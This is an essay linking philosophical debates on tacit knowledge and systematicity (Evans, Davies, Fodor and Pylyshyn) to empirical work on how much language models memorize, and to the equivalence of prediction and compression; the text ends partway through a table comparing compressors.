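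From the 1950s onwards, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that language can't be a set of learned habits, because it allows unlimited sentences. He concluded that speakers must unconsciously follow grammatical rules, and that these rules operate on symbols arranged in a hierarchy, with phrases inside larger phrases (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). Chomsky also thought that children are born with principles that help them find the rules, but the argument from unlimited sentences doesn't depend on that.

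### Davidson on what makes a language learnable

In 1965 the philosopher Donald Davidson applied similar reasoning to meaning. He called an expression a semantic primitive if a learner can't work out its meaning from the meanings of other expressions, as with "cat". A learner has to pick up each primitive separately, which takes time, so nobody could finish learning a language with infinitely many of them. A learnable language must therefore have a finite number of primitives, and speakers must be able to derive the meaning of everything else.

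The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that forming unlimited sentences from finite means requires recursion, which is applying a procedure to its own results. For example, a speaker who can get from "Ann" to "Ann's mother" can go on to "Ann's mother's mother". The requirement of finite means also rules out some theories of meaning, such as one that treats every quotation as a name without structure. English would then contain infinitely many unrelated names, one for each string of words that someone could put in quotation marks.

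Pagin (2019), in *Compositionality in Davidson's Early Work*, notes that readers have almost always taken Davidson to be arguing about what natural languages must be like. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, Davidson wasn't interested in the further question of what goes on inside a speaker. The same article compares speakers to a cyclist, who doesn't need to know the complicated equations that describe how cyclists get round a corner without falling over. A sharper criticism, *Davidson on learnable languages* (*Mind*, 1978), denies that Davidson had shown that we need a theory with finitely many primitives even to explain how people learn a language and understand new sentences.

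The cyclist comparison shows that a description of an ability can be correct without describing its mechanism. Even so, something in the speaker has to produce the right interpretation of each new sentence, and whatever it is, it can't be a separate memory for each one.

### Quine's worry about equivalent grammars

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), the philosopher W. V. Quine considered it too obvious to need defending that people have not learned each sentence separately. He accepted that speakers must have acquired some "recursive habit of mind", but objected to the further step of attributing one particular set of rules to them.

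Quine imagines two different English grammars that generate exactly the same infinite set of sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar and boys at another learn it from the second, but they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* the behaviour of all the boys, meaning they describe it correctly, but each *guides* only the boys who learned it. Native speakers learned neither grammar, but Chomsky held that one set of rules is still the right one because native speakers follow it unconsciously.

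Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, while an equivalent grammar divides it into A and BC. Asking native speakers which division is correct doesn't help, because we don't yet know what would make either answer true. Quine therefore insists that any grounds for preferring one grammar must lie in speakers' dispositions, beyond their judgements about which strings are sentences. Without such grounds, there would be no fact about which grammar they followed.

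Quine left open the possibility of such evidence, and suggested looking at which transformations and inferences people accept. For instance, English speakers turn "Ann ate the fish" into "It was the fish that Ann ate", but never into "It was fish that Ann ate the". This is some reason to think they treat "the fish" as a unit.

In 1968 the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that if a machine reproduces what a person does by running through certain instructions, we can infer from like effects to like causes that the person tacitly knows the same instructions. Johnson and Lepore, in *Knowledge and Semantic Competence*, reply that infinitely many mechanisms would produce any finite record of human behaviour, so Fodor needs a further test to determine which simulation is right.

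### Evans's language of a hundred sentences

In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans used a tiny language to show what such a test might look like. The language has ten names, "a" to "j", and ten predicates, "F" to "O". Each sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. The name "a" refers to John and "b" to Harry; "F" means bald and "G" means happy.

We can describe the language by listing its 100 sentences with their meanings. "Fa" means that John is bald, "Fb" that Harry is bald, "Ga" that John is happy, and so on. We can also describe it by giving the meanings of its twenty words and adding the rule that a sentence is true if its predicate applies to whatever its name refers to. To interpret "Gb", we look up "b" (Harry) and "G" (happy), apply the rule, and conclude that the sentence is true if Harry is happy. These 21 statements yield the same 100 meanings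 as the list, so both descriptions fit everything that a competent speaker says and understands.

The brain's limited capacity can't settle how a speaker is organized here, since anyone could memorize 100 sentences. Capacity would matter in a language with 10,000 names and 10,000 predicates, where the list would have 100 million entries and the alternative 20,001 statements. By keeping the language small, Evans separates how a speaker is organized from how much a speaker can store.

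Evans answers that the two descriptions imply different causes inside the speaker. Wright (1986) explains in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?* that, for Evans, the basic statements of a theory of meaning describe a speaker's dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean. Evans intends these dispositions to be real states that produce behaviour. If the list is right, the speaker has 100 separate states, whereas if the twenty-word description is right, a single state connected with "a" helps produce the responses to all ten sentences about John.

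This affects how speakers learn. Suppose a speaker meets a new name, "k", and learns that "Fk" means that Kate is bald. A speaker with the twenty-word arrangement can now also understand the other nine sentences containing "k", while a speaker with the list understands only "Fk".

It also affects which sentences speakers lose. If an illness destroys the state for "a", the speaker loses the ten sentences containing "a" and keeps the other 90. A damaged list could lose the same ten entries, but if every set of ten were equally likely to be lost, the chance that all ten would share a word would be about 1 in 870 billion. Johnson and Lepore report that Evans also mentioned tests of the structure people perceive in sentences. Evans thought that a full causal explanation of comprehension, presumably in terms of the nervous system, would let us see directly which description was correct.

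Learning and loss are still behaviour, but unlike a record of which sentences someone understands today, they show which abilities come and go together. A common cause should be visible in that pattern.

### Davies on loss and revision

The philosopher Martin Davies, who developed Evans's proposal, noticed that patterns of loss can mislead. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) describes his counterexample, in which a speaker stores the list of 100 sentences in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Each cell needs two kinds of nutrient, and the supply lines run along the rows and columns, so a blocked line wipes out every sentence with a certain name or a certain predicate. The speaker loses the same sentences as someone who has forgotten a word, despite having stored only a list.

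Davies objects that the supply lines are not sensitive to the information in the cells, and therefore looks at how speakers revise what they know. If this speaker discovers that the "a" in "Fa" refers to James and not to John, only one cell changes, whereas in a speaker with a single state for "a", the correction affects all ten sentences.

Revision can even distinguish the twenty-word description from a third one, which has no general rule for combining words. In the third description, the statement for each predicate also says how to combine that predicate with a name. Suppose a speaker learns that "Fa" means that John *was* bald, and attributes the past tense to the way the two words combine. A speaker who uses a general rule will then read all 100 sentences in the past tense, while one who uses separate instructions for each predicate will change only the ten sentences containing "F".

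| | List of sentences | Twenty words and a general rule | Instructions in each predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic statements | 100 | 21 | 20 |
| Sentences understood after one example with a new name | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Sentences lost along with the statement about one predicate | none has its own statement | 10 | 10 |
| Sentences affected by a change in how words combine | 1 | 100 | 10 |

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* questions whether revision is safer evidence than loss, since something like the nutrient story might explain revision too. For example, a clerk in the speaker's head might copy every correction to the other cells in the same row. But a clerk who can find all the sentences containing "a" and make the same correction in each is already a mechanism that works on a shared part. The speaker would have structure for revising the list, though not for using it. The Internet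 Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar possibility about learning, that knowledge of rules might be like training wheels that a cyclist later takes off.

Wright's broader objection, as Johnson and Lepore summarise it, is that one can always make the evidence for one set of dispositions fit another by adding suitable assumptions about hidden causes. That is true, but it applies to most scientific evidence. The nutrient story requires supply lines that happen to follow the grammar of the language, and without independent reason to believe in them, the common cause remains the better explanation.

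Davies called this kind of common-cause structure "tacit knowledge." In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) places it between explicit knowledge of a rule and merely behaving in accordance with one. Davies denied that neural networks could have it. Budding disagrees and cites a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues, who edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The edited model also described walking past the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. The experiment applies Davies's test of revision by changing the inside of the system directly.

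Whether such a state deserves to be called knowledge is a separate question from whether it is the common cause of ten responses. Evans didn't regard it as a belief. Someone who believes that a soup contains cyanide can use that belief to avoid the soup, warn a friend or poison an enemy, whereas the state behind a word's meaning is used only for speaking and understanding.

### Competence and performance

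In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn used the older argument against connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. They start from productivity, the capacity to produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences or thoughts. They argue that a finite mind can have this capacity only if it builds complex representations out of simpler ones, and that connectionist networks have no such representations.

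The obvious objection is that nobody has ever produced an unlimited number of sentences. Chomsky's followers answer it by distinguishing competence, what a speaker's knowledge of the language would allow with unlimited memory and time, from performance, what the speaker actually manages. Unlimited competence is therefore an idealization. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland saw no need for it, pointing out that people can hardly understand "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which has only two embedded clauses, one inside the other.

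Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that other repeated structures are easy, such as the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, in which each clause describes the last thing mentioned in the clause before. They also observe that people often do better with more time, more motivation, or pencil and paper. This suggests that the limit is partly in the workspace and not in the method. Similarly, paper helps someone who adds by carrying digits from column to column, but it wouldn't help someone who had memorized the answers.

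Such evidence supports distinguishing a method from the resources available for using it, but it doesn't show that the method would work at every length. Researchers face the same uncertainty when a transformer fails on inputs longer than those it was trained on. Fodor and Pylyshyn concede that no argument could force anyone to accept the idealization, and that the test is whether it leads to successful science. They think it has, but they set the dispute aside and look for a premise their opponents already accept.

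### Systematicity

That premise is systematicity, which means that anyone who can understand some sentences can also understand certain others. No native speaker of English understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast this with learning a language from an enormous phrase book. A tourist could memorize how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. The phrase book is a bad model of how people learn grammar, though quite a good model of how they learn vocabulary, since someone can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer".

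They explain the pattern by assuming that both sentences have the same parts, and that "John" and "the girl" are phrases of the same type, so either can go where the other goes. They then apply the same reasoning to thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the mental representations of the two thoughts must have the same parts. Fodor called a system of such representations a language of thought.

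The argument uses only ordinary sentences as evidence and doesn't assume anything about what people could do with unlimited memory. Like Evans's argument from patterns of learning and loss, it relies on the fact that certain abilities occur together.

### Replies from the connectionists

According to *Connectionism and the language of thought*, some connectionists declined the challenge because they thought the supposed regularities were spurious. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn had misdescribed their opponents, who had made many attempts to build structured representations in networks.

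Paul Smolensky's 1990 method is the best-known attempt. It represents each thing and each role by a vector. For example, let John be (2, 1) and the girl (1, 3), and let the lover role be (1, 1) and the loved role (1, −1). To put John in the first role, we multiply each of John's numbers by each of the role's numbers, which gives (2, 2, 1, 1). Putting the girl in the second role gives (1, −1, 3, −3). Adding the two gives (3, 1, 4, −2) for "John loves the girl". The same procedure gives (3, −1, 4, 2) for "the girl loves John".

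The network can recover the parts. To find out who does the loving in (3, 1, 4, −2), it averages the first two numbers and then the last two, which gives (2, 1), the vector for John. Yet none of the four numbers stands for John alone. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the parts of such a vector therefore aren't really present, as words are in a written sentence, and so can't cause anything. But the vector for John contributes to every representation of a thought about John, and changing it would change what the network recovers. That is enough for internal structure, even if it isn't a language of thought. The disagreement is about what kind of structure explains systematicity, and the behaviour of speakers doesn't settle it. By 1994 there were many such models, but according to *On being systematically connectionist*, published that year, it was generally unclear whether they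 met the challenge.

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argues that neither side explains systematicity. A system of symbols could have a rule that allows only "John" before "loves" and only "the girl" after it. Its representations would have parts, but it couldn't represent the girl as loving John. Networks can likewise be systematic or not, depending on their weights. Each side gets systematicity only by assuming suitable rules or weights, and Aizawa doesn't accept an assumption chosen to fit the facts as an explanation of them. This is a serious problem for the claim that structured representations guarantee systematicity. The inference from systematicity to shared parts can still hold, because evidence only has to be more probable on one hypothesis than on its rival. Shared parts make it fairly likely that someone who understands one of the two sentences will understand the other, whereas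 for someone relying on a phrase book it would be a coincidence every time.

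## How much a model can memorize compared with its training data

Evans kept his language small enough for a speaker to store all of it. The argument about language models concerns the opposite case, where there is too much to store, so it depends on how much a given number of weights can hold. A 16-bit weight can hold at most 16 bits, which limits a model with 8 billion weights to 16 gigabytes. Training fills only part of this space, and researchers have to measure how much.

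### Storing random strings

If a model predicts a sentence from its training text well, it may have stored that sentence, or it may just have learned English. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided this problem by training models on random strings, which leave nothing to generalize because no string helps to predict another. Each string had 64 tokens, each picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A choice among 2,048 tokens takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a string takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits.

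The probabilities that a trained model gives to the tokens of a string determine how many bits it takes to write the string down with the model's help. If a string now takes only 100 bits, the model must contain the other 604. For N strings,

bits memorized = 704 × N − bits needed to encode the N strings with the trained model.

With few strings, the model stores nearly everything. As the number of strings grows, the total number of bits it stores rises and then levels off, and the highest total is the model's memorization capacity. For example, a model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, or 3.65 bits per weight, enough for some 35,700 complete strings. The researchers put the overall figure at about 3.6 bits per weight, and individual models with 16-bit weights ranged from about 2.9 to 3.9. Doubling the length of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average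 only from 3.51 to 3.83.

The paper covers models with 500 thousand to 1.5 billion weights, but its capacity measurements come from models with roughly 100 thousand to 20 million. The researchers used the larger models to test a capacity-based prediction of how well one can tell from a model's loss whether a passage was in its training data. The prediction was usually accurate to within 1.5 percentage points. This gives some indirect support for applying the figure of 3.6 to larger models, but that is still an extrapolation.

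Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement on a model with 2.2 million weights and found 3.04 bits per weight after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000. Each doubling of training time added less than the one before, but the figure was still rising slowly at the end, so such measurements are lower bounds.

With ordinary text, a model can also learn things that help with text it has never seen. Morris and colleagues call this generalization, and they call information about particular training passages unintended memorization. To separate the two, they use a reference model trained on much more text. If encoding a passage takes 200 bits with the reference model and 150 with the model under test, the 50-bit difference counts as unintended memorization. If the reference model encodes the passage in as few bits or fewer, the amount is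 zero.

When the training set grew beyond what the models could store, unintended memorization fell and predictions on new text improved. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store passages separately has to share information between them. If so, limited capacity would itself lead models to develop reusable parts during training.

### Storing facts and labels

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender. These facts contain about 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. Models with 1 million to 500 million weights then learned them from short biographies. The researchers counted only the bits in the names and facts, not stock phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance from".

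When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 repetitions, they stored about 1 bit per weight. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce the amount stored, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier studies trained their models too briefly and tuned the training settings too little. They looked for the smallest transformer that could learn every fact in a random set, and found that its layers had to grow only very slowly as the set grew. But each model had a table with a separate vector for every person or thing, and this table grew in proportion to the number of facts. The largest set held 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits. The layers had 4,617 weights,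 so storing the facts in the layers alone would have taken about 150 bits per weight, far more than a 32-bit number can hold. The table contained 99% of the weights and must have held most of the information. Across all weights, the models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight for the larger sets, which agrees well with Allen-Zhu and Li's result.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found a much lower figure, 0.785 bits per weight, for tiny transformers that had to memorize one random label for each random input.

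| Study | What the models stored | Number of weights | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | random strings | 100 thousand to 20 million | about 3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues | random strings | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | facts in invented biographies | 1 million to 500 million | about 2 |
| Basareh and colleagues | random facts | up to about 320 thousand | 2.04 to 2.19 |
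| Song and Ye | one random label per input | 5,500 to 20,700 | 0.785 |

The studies differ in what they count. Morris and colleagues include partial compression of strings that a model can't fully reproduce, whereas Basareh and colleagues require every answer to be right. Allen-Zhu and Li's total leaves out the capacity their models used to learn the wording of the biographies.

Training settings probably explain much of Song and Ye's low figure. They used weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Both make it harder to retain arbitrary details. Each of their inputs also came with a single label worth about 7 bits, compared with 704 bits in one of Morris's strings, so the model may have used a larger share of its weights to tell the inputs apart. How much each factor contributes is unclear.

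These figures describe what ordinary training achieves at ordinary numerical precision, and none of them is a mathematical limit. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, prove that a transformer can memorize N labels with a number of weights that grows roughly as the square root of N. At that rate, a million yes-or-no labels would need something like a thousand weights. However, each weight would have to store about a thousand bits, and real weights have 16 or 32.

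### Eight billion weights and 15 trillion tokens

The smaller version of Apertus, a Swiss model, has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). At 3.6 bits per weight, a model of that size can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes.

Morris and colleagues say that 15 trillion tokens take up around 7 terabytes. That is too small for raw text, since it allows less than half a byte per token. Even storing each token as a number, with a vocabulary of 128,000, would take 17 bits per token, or 32 terabytes in all. Meta's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters per token on English text, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At one byte per character, the raw text would take up 59 terabytes. As a rough check, *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a collection of web text in which 3 trillion tokens take up 8 terabytes after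 compression. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would take up 40 terabytes.

The raw text is therefore about 16,000 times larger than the model's capacity, but the fair comparison is with the text's compressed size. The capacity figure counts random bits, which can't be compressed, whereas much of any English text is predictable from the rest. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* that a model's loss on a text gives the number of bits to which the model can compress it.

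In *LLMZip* (2023), a model with 7 billion weights compressed a standard test file to 0.71 bits per character and another document to 0.84. The higher figure is the safer one to use, because *Llamazip* (2025) judges that the document was probably not in the model's training data. The calculation is then:

15 × 10¹² tokens × 3.94 characters × 0.84 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 6.2 × 10¹² bytes.

That is 6.2 terabytes, or about 1,700 times the model's capacity. (Morris's 7 terabytes would be about right for compressed text.) Huang and colleagues note that decompressing the text also requires the weights of the model that compressed it, but here those add only about 14 gigabytes. Each token contains about 3.3 bits that the model can't predict, while the weights can store only about 0.002 bits per token.

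The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. Even if every weight stored its full 16 bits, the compressed text would be nearly 400 times too large to fit in the weights. If every passage occurred 100 times, the distinct text would still be about 17 times too large at 3.6 bits per weight. *Llamazip*'s program needed 2.07 bits per character on average, which would raise the compressed size to 15 terabytes.

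The gap is much smaller for the largest current models. At 3.6 bits per weight, the 1.6 trillion weights of DeepSeek's V4-Pro could store 720 gigabytes. Its 33 trillion training tokens would compress to about 14 terabytes on the same assumptions, only 19 times as much. V4-Pro uses a small part of its weights for each token, but this may not reduce its capacity much, since Allen-Zhu and Li found that such designs reduced capacity by a factor of only about 1.3. So a model like V4-Pro could store a substantial part of its training text, but not all of it.

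### What models recall word for word

A model with a capacity 1,700 times smaller than its training text can store a much larger share of some passages than of others, because training repeats some material far more often and repetition has a large effect on storage. Tan and colleagues added a small set of extra weights to an existing model and trained them on data in which they had hidden random eight-digit numbers, each worth 26.4 bits. After three passes through the data, the extra weights stored 4.5 bits of a number that occurred once in the data, 18.9 bits of one that occurred four times and 23.8 bits of one that occurred 16 times.

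Facts follow a similar pattern. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on 1,400 questions ranging from common knowledge to very obscure facts. A model can't work out the answers, such as the year an institution was founded, by reasoning. Even if it can narrow the year to a 500-year period, it must store about 9 bits to give the exact year. Across 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights. Larger models got more of the rare facts right, but even one with 1.6 trillion weights couldn't reliably identify the work of little-cited researchers. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although their reasoning had improved. We would expect these results if such facts have to be stored one by one.

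Models can also store very long passages. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. Most models had not memorized most of the books, even in part, but Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights had memorized a few completely, including the first Harry Potter novel. Given that book's opening words, it would reproduce nearly the whole text.

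A large model has enough capacity to memorize many whole texts. A novel of 450,000 characters compresses to about 47 kilobytes at 0.84 bits per character. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights could store more than 600,000 such novels if it stored nothing else. The capacity argument therefore doesn't rule out that a particular famous text, or a popular question with its answer, is stored in the weights.

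A model can also reproduce training text without having stored it, because some text is easy to predict. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from their training text and asked models to complete passages from it. When the training set was large enough, the models completed these passages no more often than passages they had never seen. Predictability might explain a match with a standard legal notice or a list of consecutive numbers, but it can't explain a match with an entire novel.

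How developers train a model also affects what it can recite. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested models with up to 8 billion weights, whose training data included repeated passages from old books. Each model received 50 tokens of a passage, and its next 500 were compared with the original using a score on which an exact copy gets 1. After 128 repetitions, the largest model scored above 0.95 on most passages. A second version left 2% of the tokens out of the loss, so training never rewarded the model for predicting them. It scored below 0.4 on recall but did as well or better on ordinary tasks. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used a variant of this method for Apertus and found that it suppressed word-for-word recall even after 128 repetitions. These models had ample capacity to store the passages, so a model's failure to recite text doesn't show that it lacked that capacity.

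### Small tasks whose full table would fit

Many tests of language models use tasks so small that a complete table of answers would easily fit in the weights. Adding two numbers of up to four digits gives 10⁸ possible problems, each with an answer of about 14 bits. The full table takes 1.4 billion bits, about 5% of the capacity of a model with 8 billion weights. With numbers of up to five digits, there are 10¹⁰ problems and the table takes about 175 billion bits, six times the capacity. Capacity alone therefore rules out a complete table for this model only once the numbers can have five digits. A table for shorter numbers would fit, but the model could copy it only from training text that contained the sums.

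A model can have room for a table of answers without using one. Song and Ye trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number p, where a divided by b is the whole number below p that leaves remainder a when multiplied by b and divided by p. If p is 7, then 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves remainder 3. With p = 107, a full table of answers to the 11,342 possible problems takes about 77,000 bits. One of the models had about 137,000 weights, enough to store about 107,000 bits even at Song and Ye's low figure for bits per weight.

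The researchers trained this model on half of the problems ten times, each from a different random starting point. In at least one run, it was solving 98% of the other half by the time it had learned the training half. Larger models usually memorized the training problems first and solved the new ones only later, a delay known as grokking.

This result counts against the idea that models generalize only when they lack the capacity to memorize more. Song and Ye suggest that speed matters too, and that a model generalizes at once if training reaches a general solution before it can memorize the examples. The task is too small for capacity to rule out a lookup table, but the model's answers to the new problems do. A table of the training half would match the remaining answers only by chance, about one time in a hundred.

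## Why a good predictor is a good compressor

The estimate that 15 trillion tokens of training text compress to about 6 terabytes depends on treating a model's loss on a text as the length of the compressed text in bits. This equivalence follows from work Claude Shannon published in 1948, and it is why researchers often describe training a language model as training a compressor.

### From probabilities to bits

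Suppose a sender and a receiver agree on a code that gives each possible message its own string of 0s and 1s, called a code word. No code word may be the beginning of another, so that the receiver can tell where a message ends. Shorter code words therefore rule out more of the other possible code words. If one message has the code word 0, no other code word can start with 0, which uses up half of all possible strings. A code word of two bits uses up a quarter, and one of n bits uses up 1/2^n. The shares of all the code words can't add up to more than 1.

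Messages are shortest on average when each one's share of the strings equals its probability. A message with probability 1/8 should get an eighth of the strings, so its code word should be 3 bits long. In general, an event of probability p should take −log₂ p bits, which is also the formula for a model's loss. For four messages with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the code words 0, 10, 110 and 111 have exactly these lengths. They average 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits if all four had the same length. Shannon proved that no code can have a lower average, and called this minimum the entropy.

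A code based on wrong probabilities uses more bits than necessary. If a coin lands heads three times in four, the minimum is an average of 0.81 bits per toss, but a code designed for a fair coin uses 1 bit. A language model's average loss likewise consists of the entropy of the text plus a penalty for the model's wrong probabilities, and training can reduce only the penalty. As *Information Capacity* (2025) points out, the true probabilities of text cannot be obtained, so nobody knows how much of a model's remaining loss is avoidable.

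### Arithmetic coding

These ideal code lengths are rarely whole numbers. A token with probability 0.9 should take 0.15 bits, but no code word is shorter than one bit. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, avoids the problem by giving a single code word to the whole text.

The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. It divides the interval among all the tokens in the vocabulary in proportion to the model's probabilities, and keeps only the part that belongs to the token that comes next in the text. It then divides that part in the same way for the following token. For "The cat sat down", the steps might be:

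| Token | Probability given the text so far | Cost in bits | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 to 0.5 |
| cat | 0.2 | 2.32 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| sat | 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.15 to 0.21 |
| down | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.204 |

"Cat" doesn't start at 0 because tokens earlier in the vocabulary take up the first 30% of the interval. The final interval is 0.054 wide, the product of the four probabilities. To identify it, the encoder writes binary digits, each of which selects the lower or upper half of the remaining range. The digits 00101 narrow the range to 0.15625 to 0.1875, which lies inside the final interval, so 5 bits are enough. The ideal code lengths of the four tokens add up to 4.21 bits, while rounding each up to a whole number would have given 6.

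The receiver needs the same model to decode the text. The number lies between 0 and 0.5, so the first token is "The". The receiver then runs the model on "The", divides that interval as the encoder did, and finds that the number lies in the part for "cat".

In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) put the excess over the ideal size at no more than 2 bits for a text of any length. A novel with an ideal size of 378,000 bits might take 378,002. Rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic add a little more, but the model's total loss in bits is, for practical purposes, the size of the compressed file.

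Converting a compressor into a predictor is less reliable. If adding the letter "a" to a text makes the compressed file 3 bits longer, we can read this as a probability of 1/8 for "a". In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tried this with gzip, a common file compressor. The resulting predictor continued a Wikipedia passage about the House of Lords with jumbled letters, whereas a language model wrote fluent sentences about peers.

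Mazor and colleagues prove that a compressor that preserves alphabetical order, as arithmetic coding does, can always be converted into an equally good predictor. For other compressors, the conversion can fail badly if, as most cryptographers believe, some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For example, each line of a file might give the product of two 1,000-digit primes, followed by the primes. A compressor can store only the primes and multiply them again later. A model that reads from left to right would have to factor the product to predict the primes, and if it can't, it needs about 50% more bits than the compressor. A high loss therefore doesn't show that a text lacks regularities.

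### Kolmogorov complexity

The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov defined a limit on compression that doesn't depend on any particular model. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then stops. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant, which is the same for every string. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, and so do the first million digits of π, although they look random. But most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in 1,000 can be shortened by 10 bits or more.

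No program can compute this quantity for every string. If one could, we could use it in a program that goes through all strings in order of length and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. That program would be far shorter than a billion bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print. We also can't find the complexity by running every shorter program, because some never stop and there is no general way to tell which. We can still find upper bounds, since any compressed file, together with the program that unpacks it, is a description of the original.

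### Counting the model as well as the data

A fair comparison has to count everything the receiver needs, including the model. The simplest way to do this is the two-part code, which sends the model first and then the data as encoded with it:

total length = L(M) + L(D|M).

L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and L(D|M) is the model's loss on the data. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the model with the smallest L(M) + L(D|M). A more complicated model is worth choosing only if it shortens the encoded data by more bits than it adds to the model's description.

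With a two-part code, a neural network that predicts well can still compress badly. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, used CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training pictures sorted into ten classes. Listing the classes without any model takes 166,000 bits. The weights of one network that classified 92.9% of new pictures correctly took up 428 million bits, about 2,500 times as many. Even networks that engineers had shrunk needed more than 80 times as many bits as the plain list. The network had learned something about the pictures, but writing out every weight is a wasteful way to describe what it learned.

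Prequential coding sends the labels without sending the network's weights. The sender and the receiver both have the pictures, the same untrained network and the same training program, but only the sender has the label giving each picture's class. The sender encodes a first batch of labels using the untrained network, which gives no compression. Both sides then train their copies of the network on that batch, and the sender uses the improved network to encode the next one. They repeat this until the receiver has all the labels and can reproduce the trained network.

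The network predicts each label before training on it, and that prediction determines how many bits are needed to encode the label, so memorizing the label afterwards can't reduce the number. A network can learn to reproduce completely random labels, but each new one will still take at least log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits on average. With the real labels, Blier and Ollivier's total for CIFAR10 was 45,300 bits, or 27% of the length of the plain list. For a collection of handwritten digits, it was 2%.

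A small example shows how this method accounts for the model's complexity. Suppose the data are seven answers, all "yes", and a predictor estimates the chance of another "yes" as (yes answers so far + 1) ÷ (answers so far + 2). It gives the answers probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 7/8. The product is 1/8, so encoding all seven takes 3 bits. After the seventh answer, the predictor's estimate is 8/9, and encoding the same answers at that probability would take only 1.2 bits. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, call the difference, here 1.8 bits, the regret, and use it as a measure of the model's complexity. When they trained image classifiers, the regret correlated at more than 0.9 with how much worse the classifiers did on new pictures than on their training pictures.

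This method suits language models because training already produces the necessary numbers. If training passes over the text once, the loss on each batch is measured before that batch changes the weights, and the sum of these losses is the prequential code length. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) treats a whole training run as lossless compression of the training text. The code length is the area under the training loss curve, and Finzi and colleagues roughly estimate how much structure the model has learned from the part of that area above the final loss.

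The total is only an upper bound on the shortest description of data and model together, as *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) points out. For a model trained on a very large amount of text, the bound on the model's share of that description can be loose. If a model with 8 billion weights averages a loss 0.05 bits per token above its final level over 15 trillion tokens, the regret is 94 gigabytes, although the weights written out in full take up only 16 gigabytes. Prequential coding has a clear advantage over writing out the weights when they are large compared with the data, as they were for CIFAR10.

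### Language models against standard compressors

Delétang and colleagues tested language models on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale image patches and recorded speech. The largest was Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. They compared it with the general-purpose compressors gzip and LZMA2, and with PNG and FLAC, which are designed for images and sound. Chinchilla accepts only text, so they converted the image and sound data into characters. The table gives compressed sizes as percentages of the original.

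| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
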